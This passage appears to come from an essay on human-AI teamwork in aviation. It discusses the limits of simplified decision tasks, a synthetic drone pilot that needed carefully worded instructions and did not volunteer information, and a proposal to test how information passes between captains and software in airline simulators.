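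The tasks also simplify the goal. In Lee's experiment, three numbers represented each patient, and the rules specified exactly how to make trade-offs. A captain has no formula for weighing a possible heart attack against 200 missed connections, and nobody can give her a correct ranking to check hers against.

Some older machines needed much more careful language than current agents do. The synthetic drone pilot could fail to understand a misspelled place name, and its human teammates had instructions to write in short, complete sentences such as "The next waypoint is TKE." The pilot also failed to offer teammates what they needed before they asked. That weakness is a better guide to what researchers should test now, because current agents also overlook things that nobody has mentioned.

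Airlines could fill some of these gaps in the simulators where their crews already train. An instructor could tell only the captain that the passenger has recovered, or send only the software the news that the hospital has closed, and record how long the information takes to reach the other. The delays would probably be shorter than on an ordinary flight, because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong and check more carefully.
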